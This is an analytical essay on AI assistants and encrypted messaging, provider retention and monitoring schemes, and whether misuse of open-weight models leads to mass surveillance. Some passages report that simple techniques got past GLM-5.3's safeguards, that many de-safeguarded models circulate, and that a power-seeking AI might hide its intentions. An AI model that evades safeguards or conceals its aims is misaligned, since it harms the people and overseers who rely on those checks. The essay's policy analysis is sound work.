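An AI assistant on a phone can read messages that the phone has already decrypted. At a conference in March 2025, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, warned that an agent asked to find a concert, buy tickets and tell the user's friends would need access to the user's browser, bank card, calendar and messages. She thinks the agent would almost certainly send some of this data to a company's servers, where end-to-end encryption no longer protects it. "Secure Messaging and AI Don't Mix", an article on the ACLU's blog *Free Future*, takes a similar position.

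Even if the journalist avoids assistants herself, her source's assistant can read everything she sends him. The police could then also approach the company that runs the assistant, which neither she nor her source thinks of as carrying their messages.

In May 2025, Signal began blocking Microsoft's Recall by default from capturing Signal chats on Windows. Recall regularly saves pictures of a computer's screen so that the user can search them later. Microsoft says that Recall is optional, that the pictures stay encrypted on the computer, and that users have to confirm their identity to see them. Storing the pictures locally keeps them away from Microsoft, but it also leaves a searchable archive, possibly including messages the user had set to disappear, on a laptop that police might seize.

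Meta says that WhatsApp's AI features are optional and that Private Processing keeps messages hidden from Meta itself. People in a chat can also turn on a setting that stops others from using AI features there. OpenAI explains in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) that people choose which apps to connect to its always-on agents, called dots, and can set rules for them, and that a separate check takes place before a dot acts. These controls may prevent an agent from mishandling a message, but they don't make the message unreadable to OpenAI.

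In *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024), Mallory Knodel and colleagues argue that assistants should process encrypted messages on the user's device whenever possible. If the processing has to happen elsewhere, they think no third party should be able to see or use the messages, and the system should use them only to answer that user's request. They rule out training shared models on such messages, since a model may later repeat what it learned to somebody else. They also want assistants in encrypted apps to stay off until the user agrees, and they object to companies advertising end-to-end encryption without qualification if messages go to a third party by default.

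WhatsApp's summaries could meet the condition about third parties, but only as long as the protected hardware withstands attack. An agent that copies messages to an ordinary server does not meet it. Consent is harder to settle because, as Knodel and colleagues note, a conversation belongs to several people. The source who agrees to a summary is also deciding what happens to the journalist's words.

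### What a provider can no longer detect

OpenAI caught the makers of the protest-monitoring tool because it could see what they were asking ChatGPT. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to NCMEC. A provider that cannot see requests, and does not check them automatically, would miss both kinds of misuse.

Companies used to offer some business customers zero data retention, where the provider deletes each request and answer after processing them. Anthropic ended this for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and required at least 30 days' storage, even for customers whose contracts had promised none, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page applies the same rule to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and allows longer storage for safety investigations or legal demands. Anthropic says it needs the records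 because skilled attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts so that no single request looks dangerous.

Many banks, hospitals and law firms found the rule hard to accept, and both companies have since proposed a compromise. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic describes storing the records in the customer's own cloud account, where automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse and alert the customer. Eligible businesses can have zero retention until this is ready. OpenAI's version, announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), also looks for patterns across requests, but OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of any problem and don't see the text. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child abuse so that people can review them.

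If a newspaper buys such a service, police who want its chats would normally have to ask the newspaper, which can go to court to protect its source. A freelance reporter with an ordinary subscription does not get this benefit. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's scheme does not cover consumer plans. Anthropic's scheme is for organisations.

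The same arrangement could also shield a government from its provider's scrutiny. If an interior ministry bought Anthropic's service, the alerts would go to the ministry, and no Anthropic employee would have to review them. Anthropic's examples of misuse are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen passwords, not the tracking of dissidents. OpenAI would at least learn that its system had raised an alert, if the system looked for the tracking of dissidents.

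As with client-side scanning, whoever controls the automatic checks could add leaked documents to the list of forbidden subjects. Police could also demand the alerts that the checks produce. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems. A customer whom the system wrongly flags may have to show OpenAI the conversation to appeal. Publishing the checking software would let outsiders see whether anyone had widened the list, but it would also help attackers learn how to avoid the checks.

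## Whether misuse of open models leads to more surveillance

AI companies monitor their users partly to catch the few who want to do serious harm, but no provider monitors a model running on a private laptop. Some people argue that if anyone can use a downloaded model to cause a disaster, governments will end up watching everyone. Journalists who use open models to protect their privacy would then have less of it than if the most dangerous models had stayed closed.

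### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The general argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Physicists could not have kept the method secret for long, and no government could have collected all the glass. Even in his optimistic version, governments would have resorted to paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring after attacks on a few cities.

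Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in basic ways. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, and countries cannot reliably solve shared problems. Human motives also vary so much that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

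Openness matters here because it increases the number of people who have a dangerous ability. If N people have it, and each independently has a probability p of using it for mass killing, the chance of at least one attack is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each person able to carry out an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of at least one attack is about 1 per cent when 10,000 people have the ability, 63 per cent when a million do, and almost 100 per cent when ten million do. Punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die, so Bostrom thinks a state would have to catch attackers while they were still preparing. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

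Bostrom does not argue that his hypothesis is true, and he deliberately leaves out most of the case against surveillance. In his reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was making the world vulnerable in this way and warned that relying too heavily on governance is dangerous.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) applies the argument to open models. It treats them as a public good and opposes regulating them today, but says nobody has proposed a way to deal with their gravest risks "other than something like global surveillance". The argument depends on three premises, each of which could be false: open models add serious harm, society has no adequate defence against it, and governments respond by watching the general population.

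### How to measure added harm

Someone who commits a crime with an open model might have managed it without one. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models and with older technologies such as web search.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their six-step method. Suppose the worry is that a gang will use an open model to break into hospital computers and demand a ransom. An analyst first specifies that threat, then works out how often gangs already do this without open models and how well hospitals already defend themselves. The analyst then gathers evidence of what the open model adds to the threat, assesses how hard that addition would be to defend against, and finally states the assumptions and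 uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the group concluded that evidence was missing, not that open models were safe. Much more evidence has appeared since 2024, though a lot of it measures what models can do in tests, not what people have done with them.

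### Abusive images

The harm is best documented for sexual images of real people and of children, though Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe even this is. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection body, reported finding 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Offenders can run open image and video generators on their own computers, where no provider can refuse their requests or report them. But the foundation's total depends partly on where its analysts look, and it does not show how many of the videos came from open models.

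A closed model can cause the same harm if its provider allows it. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI later restricted Grok, but nobody can restrict a generator that offenders have already downloaded. Open models therefore probably add to this harm, though nobody has measured by how much.

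### Cyberattacks

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports hacking tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade's experience, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run on this network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

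In July 2026, a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on the same network. It also tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. The last row of the table comes from *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) and concerns the open-weight model that Z.ai released the following month.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
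|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed on the 32-step network | Kimi K3: 17; GLM-5.2: 11 | Best American models: 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | Kimi K3: 1 | Two best: 6 and 7 |
| Chrome flaws that gave full control of the target program | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Best models: 20 of 41 on average |
| Working exploits in 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 |

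These tests measure capability. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure there was a route through it. Kimi K3's one success suggests that it can attack a small, badly defended company once somebody has given it access. GLM-5.3's result is more worrying because it came close to that of a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

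There is much less evidence that GLM-5.3 has caused actual harm. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used.

The best-known attacks involving AI used closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. This could mean that closed models are more useful to attackers, or only that attacks using them are easier to discover because their providers keep records. Investigators could help clarify this by routinely publishing which models they find on computers seized from criminals.

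### Help with biological weapons

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss for this risk before releasing it. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed o3 on questions about solving practical laboratory problems. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on these questions.

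Other leading open-weight models did about as well as gpt-oss, so releasing it may have added little. Zhang writes that OpenAI concluded the release could add new biological capabilities. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI found gpt-oss not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Both can be true if the new capabilities were small.

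A model that answers questions well may not help someone succeed in a laboratory. In mid-2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to produce a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Models have improved much since then, so the trial is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the open models of late 2026. Repeating it with those models would be the most useful test of the first premise.

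### Safeguards that are hard to remove

Removing an open model's safeguards is both cheap and common. According to Özcan and colleagues, Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that users sometimes also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless material.

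Some open models can be misused without being altered. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but AISI and CAISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with their tests of other open models.

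A more durable approach is to leave dangerous material out of training, so that the model never learns it. Moonshot did this with hacking material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's figures. Leaving this material out lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. That doubled its failure rate, but the model it replaced had scored only 33 per cent.

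Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website helps explain why the effect was so modest. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training in programming and other work, and a model that gets better at finding and fixing mistakes in software also gets better at exploiting them. Moonshot could leave out training in attacking computers, but it needed the programming training to sell a programming assistant. The score also doesn't show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the abilities the model had lost.

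The method may work better for biology, because fewer people need the dangerous parts. In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and AISI reported training models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered out dangerous biology. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of it, and the filtering didn't worsen their performance on other subjects. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question. A terrorist would need to find the right papers first, which is harder for a novice than asking a chatbot.

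### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

In computer security, defenders can use the same models as attackers. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before outsiders had a comparable model. An open-weight model lets a hospital or a small software project search its own code for vulnerabilities without showing it to a provider. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

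Zhang doubts that defenders will have the advantage. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all, and early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage at least in the short term. A hospital with old equipment and two technicians may not install a repair for months, even if a model finds the flaw in an afternoon. But repairs last, and a company can send one to millions of machines overnight.

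Nobody can update human bodies that way, because a vaccine takes a long time to reach people while a pathogen spreads by itself. Bostrom also treats biology as more dangerous than bombs. Most cities would probably survive if five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear weapon, but a single group of the same size and skill could kill billions if it could make a deadly enough pathogen.

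An attacker still needs physical materials and equipment. Özcan and colleagues want companies that make custom DNA to check orders more rigorously for dangerous sequences. Ben Brooks, who used to run public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, argues more broadly in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that a developer's safeguards are only one protection among several. Banks can block payments, security firms can repair flaws, and suppliers can control ingredients. The second premise is therefore doubtful for hacking, and for biology it depends on whether anyone can get round the controls on materials.

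### What governments do after a disaster

Scott Alexander's August 2026 blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, forecast that governments would ban open-weight models after the first serious incident. Alexander thinks the public hates paying to prepare for a threat but readily overreacts after something happens, and gives the September 11 attacks, COVID and the Hugging Face break-in as examples. He would be shocked if open models did not lead to at least a small disaster of this kind.

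Alexander does not want a ban now. He thinks campaigners should demand action in advance only when waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late. He thinks the danger of an AI system planning to seize power justifies this, because the system would try to hide its intentions until it could win. With criminal hacking, he expects billions of dollars of damage to make governments step in long before the internet collapsed. He also expects smaller bioterrorist attacks to come before a catastrophic one, because most attempts so far have killed nobody and AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. But he admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a smaller attack might not come first.

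He has tactical reasons too. Supporters of open weights are powerful and sincere, so a campaign against open weights would probably fail and use up goodwill that AI safety advocates need for other causes. He also thinks the supporters have a point about freedom and deserve the chance to show that open models can protect people from other open models.

Alexander predicts a ban on models, which is different from surveillance of everybody. A government could order hosting companies and download sites to remove the models without looking at anyone's computer. But to find copies people already had, officials would need to search homes or make devices check their own files, much as client-side scanning does. A ban could therefore lead to the outcome Bostrom describes, particularly if a second attack followed.

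Past crises have sometimes led to much more surveillance. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and the National Security Agency later relied on it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned the details in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, after a government oversight board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. During the pandemic, Singapore's government said it would use data from its contact-tracing system only to trace contacts, then admitted in January 2021 that police could obtain it for criminal investigations.

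Other responses were narrower. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the United States introduced background checks for people who worked with the most dangerous pathogens. During the pandemic, many European countries used a tracing system from Apple and Google that kept records of people's contacts on their own phones. Frightened governments can therefore choose narrower measures, but a few famous cases are not enough to establish how often they do.

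Governments also expand surveillance when there has been no disaster. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed searching private messages. Powerful open image generators were not yet widely available, so keeping AI models closed would not have prevented the proposal. A government can also react to misuse without first establishing that open models increased the risk. For example, newspapers would still report that a poisoner had used AI even if an open model had given him only information he could have found in any library.

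### Monitoring by providers

Closed models reduce one reason to watch private computers, but the companies that run them still watch their users. Anthropic's automated systems, for example, screen questions for signs of hacking or biological weapons, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). This is much less intrusive than a camera around the neck because it covers only what people type into one company's product and the company cannot arrest anyone, although police can demand its records.

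This monitoring also works best when no open model is as good as the provider's. Once an equally good one is available, careful attackers can switch to it, while the provider keeps screening everyone else. A journalist who pastes in a leaked document, for example, still gives up some privacy, even though the most dangerous users can avoid the monitoring.

Some people expect closed models to protect the world by being far ahead of open ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, wrote that a terrorist group using an open model to build a bioweapon "would probably be discovered and shut down". He expected superintelligent systems with access to American intelligence data to find the group. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* replies that this would amount to worldwide surveillance, which no country could impose alone and which would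 probably arrive too late. Someone who fears the state would therefore see Kokotajlo's solution as similar to Bostrom's.

### Responses compared by their effect on civil liberties

Governments can respond to dangerous models in ways that differ greatly in how much they reveal about ordinary people.

| Response | What happens | Effect on civil liberties |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Outsiders check a model for dangerous abilities | No records of users, but officials might block a model for political reasons |
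| Delayed release | Defenders get the model some months before the public | No records of users, but the public has to use older or hosted models for longer |
| Liability | Courts make developers or users pay for harm | No routine monitoring, but developers may stop publishing |
| Protection of targets | Companies repair software and screen orders for DNA | Checks on a small number of buyers |
| Monitoring of users | Providers or police watch what people ask or run | Records of everyone, including people under no suspicion |

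Brooks wants open models permitted by default but would accept compulsory outside tests and a written explanation of each decision to release. He thinks a government should restrict a model only on strong evidence that its risk is unacceptable and that less burdensome measures would fail. Özcan and colleagues would go further and might limit some models to verified users, which would create a record of who uses them.

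Tests do little good if some developers ignore them. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers of open-weight models act on signs of danger earlier than developers of closed models do, because they cannot correct a mistake later. Z.ai helped to write the framework and published it about three months after releasing GLM-5.3.

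A delay is useful only if defenders act during it. The present gap in hacking skills gives them four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. If a rule guaranteed a minimum gap, the journalist would have a slightly older model on her laptop, but nobody would be watching her use it. The rule would bind only developers in countries that adopted it.

Brooks points out that liability affects open developers more than closed ones, because open developers cannot control what strangers do with their models and so cannot easily limit what they might owe. If courts punish only the users, as Buterin would prefer, developers can keep publishing. But the threat of a lawsuit will not deter Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even if it meant great harm to themselves.

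Protecting targets reduces privacy the least. Software fixes and the better indoor air filters that Buterin favours require no information about anyone. Screening DNA orders requires information only about people who buy DNA. Bostrom himself suggests letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone who wants one. He considers this partial protection, since a future weapon might require only common materials such as glass and a battery. Nobody has yet shown that AI can provide such a weapon, and until someone does, a government that wants to stop biological attacks has more reason to monitor DNA sales than to search the journalist's laptop.
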